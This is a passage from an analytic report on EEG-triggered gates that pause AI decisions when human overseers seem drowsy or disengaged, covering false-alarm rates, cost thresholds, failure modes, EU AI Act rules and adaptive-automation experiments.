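*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* shows analytically that even if an alarm is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings can be false when collisions are rare enough. According to research by Sorkin and Woods cited in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is relatively low. This evidence is about alarms, but it gives some reason to prefer a high threshold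 for a gate as well.

A pause can be unnecessary even when the classifier is right. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which drivers cannot connect to any threat, from unnecessary alarms, where the system identifies a hazard but the driver does not consider the situation hazardous. The office would have a similar problem if the official was drowsy but the AI system's decision was correct. It should count both the pauses that occurred when the official was impaired and the pauses that stopped a wrong letter.

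### How often people are impaired

The 5% in the example is a guess, and the published estimates come mainly from driving. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (Macek, 2026), a report for the US Governors Highway Safety Association, cites an estimate that drivers are drowsy during 1.57% of ordinary driving, from a study that filmed more than 3,500 volunteers in their cars between 2010 and 2013. *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results* (Dingus) gives about 6% from the same study, counting drivers as drowsy if their eyes were at least 80% closed for more than 12% of the time. Much of this fourfold difference probably comes from different definitions of drowsiness.

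The estimates are much higher for truck drivers at night. Wiegand, Hanowski and colleagues (2008), in *Fatigue Analyses From 16 months of naturalistic commercial motor vehicle driving data*, studied 103 truck drivers chosen for the original project partly because they often drove at night. They compared crashes, near-crashes and other conflicts with samples of ordinary driving. Their published odds ratios imply that drivers were drowsy in about 16% of the ordinary samples when judged by eyelid closure, and about 41% when trained observers rated their faces and behaviour.

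Even a small change to the criterion can affect how many events meet it. Drivers exceeded the usual eyelid-closure limit of 12% in 9.9% of the conflicts and crashes, but they would have exceeded a limit of 8% in 20.9%. Some warning systems use both limits, giving a first alert at 8% and a full warning at 12%.

The next table applies the gate's invented sensitivity of 75% to each estimate.

| Estimate | Time impaired | Alarms warranted at 75% specificity | Alarms warranted at 95% specificity |
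|---|---|---|---|
| Car drivers, cited by Macek | 1.57% | 5% | 19% |
| Car drivers, eyelid closure, Dingus | About 6% | 16% | 49% |
| Truck drivers, eyelid closure, Wiegand and colleagues | About 16% | 36% | 74% |
| Truck drivers, observer ratings, Wiegand and colleagues | About 41% | 68% | 91% |

Crash statistics and surveys cannot replace these estimates. *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* (Owens and Dingus, 2018) reports drowsiness in 8.8% to 9.5% of the crashes examined, but drowsiness makes crashes more likely, so its share of crashes should exceed its share of driving time. In a 2023 survey cited by Macek, 19.5% of adults said that in the past month they had driven while struggling to keep their eyes open. That is a share of people, not of driving time, so someone who did it once for ten minutes counts as much as someone who did it every night.

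In laboratory studies, lapses depended strongly on sleep and on the task. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* reports 547 responses that took longer than three seconds. All but 12 occurred after people had been awake for at least 18 hours, and 15 of the 34 participants had none during that period. In *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance*, lapses rose from 3% to 10% of trials in one attention task and from 12% to 33% in another after people had stayed up late.

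None of these studies observed people reviewing an AI system's decisions. Officials who work normal hours are probably drowsy much less often than night-time truck drivers. Inattention is probably a more common problem for officials, but the driving estimates leave it out. The office would have to estimate how often its own officials are drowsy or inattentive, for instance by planting wrong refusals, before it could predict how many pauses would be warranted.

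### From pauses to prevented errors

Even a warranted pause prevents an error only if the AI system has made one and the official would have missed it. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are faulty. The official is disengaged 5% of the time, and misses 30% of faults when disengaged and 10% when fit. The gate sends each paused decision to a second reviewer, who catches 90% of the faults that the official missed. These numbers are invented. Sensitivity and specificity are again 75%.

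| | While disengaged | While fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Faulty decisions | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Faults the official misses | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Decisions paused | 37.5 | 237.5 | 275 |
| Missed faults among paused decisions | 0.225 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| Faults the second reviewer recovers | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

If the office picked 275 decisions at random instead, they would contain 27.5% of the 2.2 missed faults, or 0.605. The second reviewer would recover 90% of these, or 0.54. The EEG therefore adds about 0.09 recovered faults per 1,000 decisions, or one extra fault in roughly 11,700 decisions, which is about 117 working days for an official who reviews 100 claims a day.

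Most of the missed faults in this example occur while the official is fit, because officials are fit most of the time. A perfect classifier would pause only the 50 decisions made during disengagement and recover 0.27 faults. Checking 275 decisions at random would recover 0.54 faults but take far more checks.

Changing the inputs shows what would make the gate clearly better than random checks.

| Change to the example | Decisions paused | Recovered by gate | Recovered at random | Ratio |
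|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 275 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Sensitivity 95% | 285 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Disengaged 20% of the time | 350 | 1.17 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Disengaged official misses 80% of faults | 275 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Specificity 95% | 85 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Disengaged 20% of the time and misses 80% | 350 | 2.52 | 1.51 | 1.7 |
| Specificity 95% and misses 80% | 85 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 3.0 |

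Raising sensitivity hardly helps, because false alarms still make up most of the pauses. Specificity and the share of faults officials miss when disengaged matter more. At 75% sensitivity, the gate would need a specificity of about 97% to recover twice as many faults as random checks if disengaged officials miss 30% of faults, or about 88% if they miss 80%.

The example also assumes that the AI system's faults are equally common whether or not the official is disengaged, which may not be true. Wiegand and colleagues found that drivers were drowsy less often before crashes and other conflicts than in ordinary driving. They attribute this to dense traffic, which kept drivers alert but also caused more conflicts. If difficult claims likewise keep officials alert and produce most of the AI system's faults, a gate triggered by disengagement would recover fewer faults than the table shows.

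### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause is worth making if the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Let p be the probability that the official is disengaged, given the EEG. The probability that the official misses a fault is then

m = m₀ + p(m₁ − m₀)

where m₀ is the miss rate when fit and m₁ the miss rate when disengaged. If f is the share of AI decisions that are faulty, r the share of missed faults that the second reviewer catches, L the loss from a wrong letter and c the cost of a pause, the office should pause when

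f · r · L · m > c

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (c/(f · r · L) − m₀)/(m₁ − m₀)

Suppose a pause costs €4, including the second reviewer's time and the claimant's delay, and a wrong letter causes a loss of €1,500. With the earlier values, f · r · L is 0.02 × 0.9 × €1,500 = €27, and the threshold is (4/27 − 0.1)/0.2, or about 0.24. At 75% specificity, only 14% of flags were warranted, so the average pause would prevent €3.44 in losses, less than the €4 it costs. At 95% specificity, with the same sensitivity, it would prevent €5.08.

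The formula also shows when the office doesn't need EEG. If a wrong letter is more than about 556 times as harmful as a pause, the threshold falls below zero, and the office should have every decision checked twice. If it is less than about 185 times as harmful, the threshold exceeds 1, and no pause is worthwhile even when the official is certainly disengaged. An EEG estimate can improve the choice only between these limits, and the range narrows as the two miss rates get closer.

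### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule needs a real probability, but a classifier's score of 0.8 need not mean that the official is impaired 80% of the time. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that officials are impaired in about 80% of the windows scored 0.8. (This is different from recalibrating a classifier for a new person, although poor personal data can spoil both.)

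Classifiers trained on equal numbers of easy and hard blocks tend to overestimate the probability of rare states. Suppose the score is calibrated for such training data, but officials are impaired only 5% of the time at work. In the training data, a score of 0.8 means the odds of impairment are 4 to 1. At work, the odds before looking at the EEG are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%. The original score would have to be about 0.86 for the corrected probability to reach the 0.24 from the cost rule.

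This correction works only if impaired and unimpaired EEG look the same at work as in training. The model can also be poorly calibrated even before the correction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI* (2025) compared classifiers that recognise imagined movements and found that, on most data sets, two of the simpler methods were better calibrated than the deep-learning methods. The result may not carry over to workload, but it is a reason to check calibration separately when choosing a network for its accuracy.

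Calibration can also change during a shift. In *Mind the road*, people's eye closure rose over time in a driving simulator and was higher when they supervised an automated car than when they drove themselves. Their own ratings of sleepiness did not differ significantly between the two conditions. If officials were impaired 2% of the time in the first hour and 15% in the last, the share of alarms that were warranted would rise from 6% to 35% with the same classifier and threshold. The gate could also use time on shift, but some of its accuracy would then come from that information rather than from the EEG, so the office should compare the gate with a fixed schedule of extra checks.

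The signal can also drift. If drying electrodes raised every score by half a standard deviation, specificity in the invented example would fall from 75% to 57%, while sensitivity would rise from 75% to 88%. The official would appear to deteriorate during the afternoon even if their condition had not changed. Recentring the scores every hour would remove this error but, like a running average, could hide real fatigue. Planting wrong refusals throughout the shift could help tell drift from fatigue, though the office would need data from many shifts.

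### A third output: "cannot tell"

A gate can leave some windows unclassified. Aricò and colleagues discarded windows in which the voltage exceeded 100 microvolts, sloped too steeply or jumped by more than 25 microvolts between consecutive samples. If most windows in a 30-second period are unusable, an average of the few that remain is unreliable, and the gate should output "cannot tell".

*Uncertainty Quantification for cross-subject Motor Imagery classification* (2024) distinguishes data uncertainty, which comes from noisy signals or uninformative features, from model uncertainty, which concerns the model itself. An official whose EEG differs from everyone's in the training data can cause model uncertainty even when good electrodes give a clean signal. A neural network's usual output is only a crude estimate of data uncertainty, so the network could assign that official a wrong score with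 high confidence.

Developers can test abstention by removing the least certain windows step by step and measuring accuracy on the rest. Accuracy should rise, but they also have to report how many windows remain. *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (2023) tested this on sepsis data. Abstaining reduced the number of wrong classifications, but the model also classified fewer cases.

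Impairment may be more common in the windows a gate cannot judge, because tired officials rub their eyes and shift in their chairs, which disrupts the EEG signal. Suppose a gate outputs "cannot tell" for 192 of the 960 windows in a shift, including 24 of the 48 impaired ones. If it flags 18 of the other 24 impaired windows, its developer can report a sensitivity of 75%, even though the gate has flagged only 18 of all 48, or about 38%. Pausing on every "cannot tell" would cover the 24 impaired windows it could not judge, but would add 168 false alarms.

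## Choosing what the gate does, and how it can fail

When the gate's score crosses the threshold, the benefits office could have it pause decisions, slow them down, ask the official to confirm each one, send them to a colleague, hide less urgent information, or let the AI system send letters without review. Each choice leads to a different kind of harm if the gate acts when the official is fit, fails to act when the official is impaired, or loses the EEG signal.

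| Action | False trigger | Missed trigger | Lost signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the decision | The claimant waits and a fit official sits idle | A wrong letter may go out | Every letter waits until someone fixes the headset |
| Slow the stream | A backlog grows | The official keeps skimming letters | The stream may stay too slow for hours |
| Ask for confirmation | Extra clicks, which soon become a habit | A careless approval goes through unquestioned | The gate asks every time, and officials click without reading |
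| Send it to a second reviewer | The colleague wastes time | Only the impaired official sees the letter | The colleague gets the whole queue |
| Hide less urgent information | A fit official may lack a detail that matters | The official stays swamped | Information may stay hidden after the overload has passed |
| Let the machine act alone | Faults that a fit official would have caught go out | An impaired official may approve faults or overrule correct decisions | Human review may end without anyone noticing |

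The last column assumes that the gate treats a missing signal as a sign of impairment. If it treated the official as fit instead, the harm would be the same as for a missed trigger.

Slowing the stream and hiding information suit an overloaded official but not a bored one. A second reviewer helps in both cases, because the decision no longer depends on the official recovering, but only if one is available. Conklin and colleagues point out that some of the conditions that raise a submarine operator's load also cut the crew off from experts on shore. An office has a similar problem during a backlog, when every colleague is busy too.

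Claims also keep arriving while decisions are held. If 40 claims arrive every hour and the official can review 50, a half-hour hold leaves a backlog of 20 that takes two hours to clear. At 48 claims an hour, the backlog is 24 and takes 12 hours to clear. A hold therefore gives the least relief when the office is close to capacity, which is when overload is most likely.

Letting the AI system act alone when the official is disengaged can let more faults through than keeping the official's review. In the invented example of 1,000 decisions with 20 faults, even a disengaged official caught 70% of the faults. If the system acted alone on the 275 decisions the gate flagged, all 5.5 faults among them would be missed, compared with 0.7 if the official reviewed them as usual. Total missed faults would rise from 2.2 to 7.0. The calculation assumes that officials never overrule a correct decision.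 If they often did, letting the system act alone would look better.

### Safe defaults for a loan and for a car

A gate needs a default for times when it has no usable estimate. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires that overseers of high-risk AI systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Whether a halt is safe depends on what happens while the system waits.

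Suppose a lender's AI system is wrong in 2% of its loan decisions, a proper review catches 90% of those errors, and each error costs €1,500. With the symbols from the cost rule, a review prevents an expected loss of f · r · L, or €27. If each hour of waiting costs h euros, holding the decision for review is worthwhile for up to

t = f · r · L/h

hours. At €1 an hour, this is 27 hours. The safe default is therefore to hold the decision, but with a deadline after which it goes to another reviewer. If the applicant would lose a house by waiting until tomorrow, h is much larger and the lender should call the second reviewer at once.

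Emergency braking requires the opposite default. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 13.9 metres every second. If it slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 13.8 metres to stop, so it can stop just short of a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. If a gate delayed braking by one second to check the driver's EEG, the car would have only 1.1 metres left to brake and would hit the pedestrian at about 48 kilometres an hour.

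A drowsy driver needs automatic braking more than an alert one does, so the gate should not be able to delay or block it. A drowsiness estimate could reasonably make the collision warning come earlier. When there is no EEG signal, the car should warn at the usual time and brake as if it had no gate.

The benefits office needs different defaults for refusals and approvals. It could hold refusals and continue any existing payments in the meantime. Sending approval letters is probably safer than holding them, because a delay could leave the claimant without rent money. The office can correct an overpayment later, though reclaiming the money can also hurt the claimant.

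A gate that uses only an EEG score cannot make these distinctions. Conklin and colleagues' untested design estimates the operator's load separately from the submarine's exposure to cyberattack. High load raises the threshold for showing the operator minor alerts, and high exposure lowers it. When the submarine is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, load is high and exposure is low, so minor alerts can wait. In a routine communications window the reverse is true, so more alerts should reach the operator. An office's gate could similarly take into account both the official's state and the harm a wrong decision would do.

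### How a gate could make supervision worse

Nobody appears to have published a full test of an EEG gate on AI decisions. The evidence for the following failures comes from EEG classifiers and, indirectly, from other alarms and automation.

| Failure | Closest evidence | Status for an EEG gate |
|---|---|---|
| False pauses teach people to ignore or bypass the gate | Hospital and computer-security alarms | Inferred |
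| An interruption costs attention | Limits of working memory | Inferred |
| A pause deepens boredom and keeps the gate closed | Reasoning about feedback | Inferred |
| A sudden change of control confuses the operator | Aircraft accidents | Inferred |
| Supervisors rely on the gate to notice their lapses | Complacency with reliable automation | Inferred |
| People alter their own signal | Effect of eye and muscle activity on EEG | Effect on scores shown; deliberate use inferred |
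| Pauses fall more often on some people | Differences in EEG accuracy between people | Unequal accuracy shown; unequal pauses inferred |

Conklin and colleagues cite research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and other research in which such alarms slowed staff's response to real events. They also cite a survey by Vectra AI, which sells security software, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% false. It is rational to learn to ignore alerts that are mostly false, but people who do so can miss a real one.

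A gate with a sensitivity and specificity of 75% could be just as unreliable, since about 86% of its flags were false in the invented shift. But officials can't ignore a hold on their work, so they would more likely override it out of habit or ask the office to switch the gate off. If the office allows overrides, it should record how often officials make them within a second or two, which is too quick to have reconsidered the letter.

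A warranted interruption can also do harm. According to research cited by Conklin and colleagues, working memory holds about four items when people can't rehearse them. An official comparing a claimant's rent, income, household size and last payment may already have reached that limit when a confirmation box appears, and may have to start the comparison again. Waiting until the official finishes the letter would avoid this, but then the gate couldn't prevent mistakes in that letter. An overloaded official may also fail to notice the box, because acute stress narrows attention.

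A gate that closes when an official seems disengaged can stay closed because the official then has nothing to do. Suppose the gate holds decisions when its disengagement score rises above 0.8 and releases them when the score falls below 0.6. The official's score settles at 0.5 when there are letters to read and at 0.7 when there is nothing to do. Once the gate closes, the official gets no letters until it reopens, so the score never falls far enough to reopen it. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome used this kind of positive feedback deliberately to test engagement indices, but here it would be accidental. The office could prevent it by limiting each hold to a few minutes and giving the official another task in the meantime.

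Changes of control create a different risk, as the Air France accident illustrates. An official has more time than a pilot, but could still believe the gate was holding a letter that it had already released. The screen should always show whether letters are waiting for the official, waiting for a colleague or going out automatically. The gate should avoid switching between these in the middle of a review unless waiting would do a lot of harm.

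Officials may also come to rely on the gate, checking less carefully because they assume the headset would detect any inattention. Even a small effect matters because most missed faults in the earlier example occurred while the official was fit. If the miss rate of fit officials rose from 10% to 11%, about 0.15 more faults per 1,000 decisions would get past both reviewers, which is more than the EEG's whole advantage of 0.09 over random checks. A rise to just over 14% would cancel the gate's entire benefit over having neither a gate nor random checks. The numbers are invented, and random checks could cause some reliance too, but a trial should measure errors in the decisions that the gate lets through as well as in those it stops.

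People can change the signal on purpose. An official paid by the number of completed reviews could clench their jaw to hide drowsiness from the engagement index, and one who wanted a break could look idle by closing their eyes. Outsiders might also influence the estimate. Conklin and colleagues leave some signals out of their load estimate partly because an attacker could manipulate them, but their design still counts alert volume towards the operator's load. An attacker could therefore send many alerts to make the operator appear overloaded, and more cases would go through without human review.

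### Who gets the false pauses

EEG classifiers work much better for some people than for others, partly because hair type affects electrode contact. Suppose two officials are each impaired for 5% of an eight-hour shift, and the classifier's area under the curve is 0.83 for the first and 0.60 for the second. If the office sets each official's threshold to detect just over half of their impaired periods, specificity would be about 90% for the first and 60% for the second. The first would spend about 46 minutes of the shift in false pauses and the second about three hours.

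A higher threshold for the second official could equalise the false pauses, but sensitivity would fall from about 54% to 18%, so claimants whose letters went to that official would get less protection. Without a better measure, the office has to choose between more false pauses for the official and less protection for those claimants. It should at least publish false-pause rates for groups of officials and exempt the affected officials from the gate without penalty. If it judged officials by how many claims they completed, the second official would look slow because of the equipment.

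Conklin and colleagues want any such system to pass a "burden-and-equity check", so that it does not systematically disadvantage operators whose normal capacity differs. Their own design estimates load for the whole room from the submarine's data, so it can't misread one person's brain signals, but it also can't detect when one crew member is struggling in conditions the rest find easy.

### Checking the supervision directly

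The office could measure missed errors instead of trying to infer them from EEG. In airport baggage screening, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether they detected the weapon. The office could plant wrong refusals in the same way, as long as the software removed them before any letter went out.

With five planted refusals a day, the office would have 100 results for each official after 20 working days. If an official's true miss rate were 10%, the standard error would be 3 percentage points. This method is far too slow to catch a lapse as it happens, but it measures the misses the office cares about, including those caused by trust, habit or ignorance of a rule. Planted cases also make errors more common, from two in 100 letters to about seven in 105. That might keep officials more attentive, since research cited by Conklin and colleagues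 found more complacency when automation's reliability stayed constant. The main weakness is that officials may learn to recognise planted cases if these look artificial.

Limiting review speed requires no sensor. If a proper check takes three minutes, an official can check at most 20 letters an hour, and software can stop sending more. This would prevent managers from setting a target that makes reading impossible, though it would not force anyone to read. Fixed breaks and rotation between tasks also limit fatigue and boredom without detecting either, but they treat everyone alike, so an official who slept badly gets the same break as one who slept well.

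Changing the work may also help with disengagement. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI system was weak and to make sure borderline tests were graded fairly, rather than check every answer. They also wanted contact with other people doing the same work. An office could give officials the doubtful claims and explain why each is doubtful, but the workshops did not test whether this helps people detect more errors.

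Choosing cases for second review by their risk is probably the strongest alternative to the gate. In the earlier example, the gate sent 275 of 1,000 decisions to a second reviewer, and these contained about 32% of the faults that officials missed. Choosing 275 decisions by risk would do better if they contained more than 32% of the missed faults. This is a low bar, because 275 randomly chosen decisions would contain 27.5% on average. The risk rule could use the AI system's own uncertainty, the amount of money involved, or known types of difficult case, such as self-employed claimants with irregular income. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first official's answer, or both may make the same mistake.

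The EU AI Act already takes this approach in one area. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a high-risk remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate. The requirement depends on the kind of decision, not on the reviewers' mental state.

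### What EU law asks of oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures proportionate to the risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. The article does not require anyone to measure an overseer's attention. An EEG gate could be one oversight measure among several, but it would not give overseers any of these abilities.

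The article does not bind anyone yet, because the amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on eligibility for public benefits and on creditworthiness. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

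### Emotion recognition and fatigue detection at work

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 18 excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue" from emotion recognition and gives fatigue detection in professional pilots and drivers as an example (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*).

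A gate that detects only fatigue therefore falls outside the ban, but one that detects disengagement probably does not. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* count EEG as biometric data and mention monitoring employees' boredom as emotion recognition. They also treat inferring students' interest and attention in education as prohibited. Mental workload is harder to classify because it is neither clearly an emotion nor clearly a physical state. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal commentary from Wolters Kluwer, also finds the ban's scope not entirely straightforward.

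The safety exception would probably not help the benefits office. The guidelines limit it to protecting life and health, and exclude other interests such as preventing theft or fraud. A wrong refusal can harm a claimant's health, but most of the errors that the gate would prevent are financial. An air traffic control centre would have a better case, but the employer would still have to show that monitoring was strictly necessary and consider whether less intrusive means, such as planted cases, breaks or second reviewers, would achieve the same purpose. According to the guidelines, continuous monitoring through wearables may also increase stress at work, which could worsen the problem that a workload gate is meant to solve.

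These guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator's *Prohibited practices* (Bundesnetzagentur) notes, and there has been little enforcement to test them against. A year after the prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

A fatigue gate could still count as a high-risk system. Annex III includes AI that allocates work according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a law firm whose system distributes cases according to associates' billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness. A gate that repeatedly moved claims from one official to another because of the first official's EEG could fall into the same category, particularly if the office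 kept the scores. The category is less likely to apply if the gate only delayed letters and did not record whose score caused the delay.

### UNESCO and US state laws

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies (UN News, 2025). According to Smedley (2025), writing for the UK National Commission for UNESCO, the Recommendation warns against workplace uses that monitor productivity or profile employees, and stresses explicit consent and transparency. *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, a law firm's summary in Inside Privacy, adds that people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology. An office that followed the Recommendation would have to let officials take off the headset mid-shift, so it would need another way to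 check their letters.

Several US states protect neural data, mostly through consumer privacy laws that are poorly suited to the workplace. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Colorado's law, as enacted, does not cover people acting as employees. California's covers employees of larger companies but not of public agencies, so it would not apply to a state benefits office.

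### Consent, access and discipline

The EU ban has exceptions for medical and safety uses but none for consent, so signed consent would not make a prohibited gate lawful. Consent matters more for a fatigue gate, but an official who would lose shifts by refusing is not choosing freely. Officials would have a real choice only if those who refused the headset could do the same work for the same pay, with more second reviews instead.

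The employer also doesn't need the EEG recording, which can contain signs of medical conditions such as epilepsy. Software on the headset could calculate the score, send only a signal to hold or release a letter, and then delete the recording. But someone has to be able to check whether the gate works and whether it pauses some officials more than others, which requires records for each person. An independent auditor could keep these records for a limited time and give managers only totals.

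Using the scores to discipline officials would be harder to defend. The Commission's guidelines allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training only if the results do not reach the human resources department and cannot affect assessment or promotion. Data collected under the safety exception may not be used for any other purpose. These limits do not cover fatigue detection, which falls outside the definition of emotion recognition, although general data protection law still applies. An employer has practical reasons to adopt the limits anyway. Most flags in the invented shift were false, so a long list of pauses would be weak evidence that an official had been inattentive. Officials who expected a reprimand for each pause would also have a strong reason to disrupt the EEG signal by clenching their jaws.

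## Testing whether the gate helps: air traffic control and flight tasks

Even where the law allows a gate, the benefits office would need evidence that it prevents errors before asking officials to wear headsets. The closest experiments, from research on adaptive automation, used live EEG to change a simulated flight task or an air traffic display. They are only indirect evidence about AI decisions, and most leave it unclear whether the improvement came from using EEG.

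### What a convincing trial needs

If the gate pauses the AI system whenever an official's workload score is high, a fall in the score after most pauses is only weak evidence that the gate helps. Scores fluctuate, so an unusually high one is usually followed by a lower one even without a pause. A pause also changes what the official is doing, which can itself change the EEG. In the NeuroChat experiment, engagement measured by EEG rose, but learning did not improve significantly. A trial therefore needs an outcome that doesn't come from the EEG, such as the share of planted wrong refusals that officials miss. It should count misses in all decisions, including those the gate lets through, and record how long claimants wait.

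If officials missed fewer refusals with the gate than without it, the pauses might have helped regardless of their timing. A random-pause control tests this by giving other officials the same number of pauses at times unrelated to their EEG. A yoked control replays one official's pauses to a colleague. Both wear headsets, but the first official's EEG determines when both AI systems stop.

These controls can give different results when the work has regular peaks. If most claims arrive at eleven each morning, one official's pauses will cluster around eleven and suit a yoked colleague fairly well, unlike random pauses. A gate that does better than random pauses but no better than yoked ones may only have detected the rush, which the office could see from the length of the queue. The trial also needs a group with no pauses, because badly timed pauses might do harm, and a gate could then outperform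 them while being no better than having no pauses.

The test should take place on later days than the calibration, because classifiers lose accuracy from one day to the next. It also has to be large. Suppose officials miss 10% of planted refusals with random pauses, and the office wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7% at the usual 5% significance level. Each condition then needs about

n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93)/0.03² ≈ 1,350

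planted refusals, where 7.84 reflects the chosen significance level and chance of detection. At five planted refusals a day, 12 officials would need about 23 working days in each condition. If some officials miss many more than others, the trial would have to be larger still. The experiments that follow are much smaller, and people typically used the EEG system for between 15 and 50 minutes.

### Switching a tracking task at NASA

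In a closed loop, a person's EEG changes the task, and the changed task then affects the EEG. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, used such a loop to choose the engagement index. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on a target, except when the computer took over while they watched. Under negative feedback, they had to steer when the index fell, and the computer took over when it rose. Positive feedback did the reverse.

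Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, notes that this experiment had only six participants and reported how often the system switched, not how well people performed. He repeated it with 36 students, who alternated between four-minute blocks of negative and positive feedback in three 16-minute trials. Because of technical problems, he had performance data for only 18 of them. Their average tracking error was 8% lower under negative feedback (11.07) than under positive feedback (12.03).

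The difference was statistically clear (p < 0.01), but it did not depend significantly on which of three EEG indices controlled the switching, even though only beta/(alpha + theta) produced the expected pattern of switches. With six students per index, the test could easily have missed a difference between the indices. Still, the result gives little reason to think that a better measure of engagement led to better tracking.

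A larger problem is that Freeman compared negative feedback with positive feedback, which takes the task away when a person's engagement is already falling. The difference in tracking may have arisen because positive feedback made it worse, not because negative feedback made it better. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* that Freeman's later experiments, which also reported better tracking, used the same comparison.

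The number of switches could matter too, since negative feedback with the beta/(alpha + theta) index switched more often. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which frequent switching helped without any EEG. Six pilots tracked better when control switched every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60 seconds. In a similar experiment with nine people, tracking was again best at 15 seconds, although participants rated their workload higher.

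### Replaying another person's switches

Prinzel and colleagues dealt with this problem by randomly assigning 36 people to three groups. In the first group, each person's own EEG switched the tracking task. Each member of the second, yoked group received the same switches as a partner in the EEG group, and the third group received a random sequence with a similar pattern. Everyone also listened for occasional high tones.

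Under negative feedback, the EEG group had lower tracking error and lower self-rated workload than either of the other groups. Its members also had larger P300 responses to the tones, which suggests that they had more spare attention. The yoked group had the same number of switches, so the timing of the switches is the most likely reason for the difference between the two groups. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the best support for using EEG to time a change in automation.

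However, badly timed switches may have hurt the control groups' performance. Participants whose attention had drifted might suddenly have had to steer, or they might have lost the task just after settling into it. The experiment also had no group that steered throughout. *A Closed-Loop System for Examining Psychophysiological Measures for Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues, 2000) did include that comparison, and Bailey and colleagues report that the EEG system improved tracking by about 15% over fully manual control. But it had no control group that also got breaks from steering, and regular breaks might have produced the same improvement without EEG.

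The three-group experiment also seems to have been reported more than once. *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (Prinzel, 1998), a doctoral thesis, describes the same design with 36 participants. *Effects of a psychophysiological system for adaptive automation on performance* (Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues, 2003) probably reports the same data again. Counting these as three successful trials would overstate the evidence.

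Bailey and colleagues also used a yoked control and found no significant benefit for performance or workload. They analysed 36 students, after excluding four who couldn't do the tasks adequately. The students tracked the marker, managed fuel tanks and watched four gauges at the same time. Automation normally corrected the gauges, but it failed in either 10% or 35% of cases, and students had to notice the failures. For half of the students, the beta/(alpha + theta) index switched the tracking task on and off. The other half received the same pattern of switches as a partner in the first half.

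| Measure | EEG group | Yoked group | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | Lower |
| Fuel management error | 159.8 | 146.3 | Lower |
| Automation failures detected | 87% | 77% | Higher |
| Displays recalled correctly | 68% | 61% | Higher |
| Self-rated workload, 0 to 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 | Lower |

The EEG group did ten points better at detecting automation failures, the measure closest to supervising an AI system. Assuming 18 students per group, the published standard deviations give a 95% interval from about 7 points worse to 26 points better, so the system could be useless or very helpful. An experiment would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference.

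One difference was statistically significant. Students whose questionnaire answers suggested that they trusted automation too readily recalled fewer displays when they received someone else's switches, but not when their own EEG controlled the switching. This result is interesting because complacent officials are among those a gate should help, but it comes from groups of about nine students and was one of many comparisons.

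The contrast with the positive result may be due to chance or to differences between the tasks. Participants in the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues had only the tones to attend to besides tracking. Bailey and colleagues gave students several demanding tasks, and relief from one might have shifted their attention to another. An official who handles claims, messages and telephone calls is more like these students.

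### Letting people ask for relief

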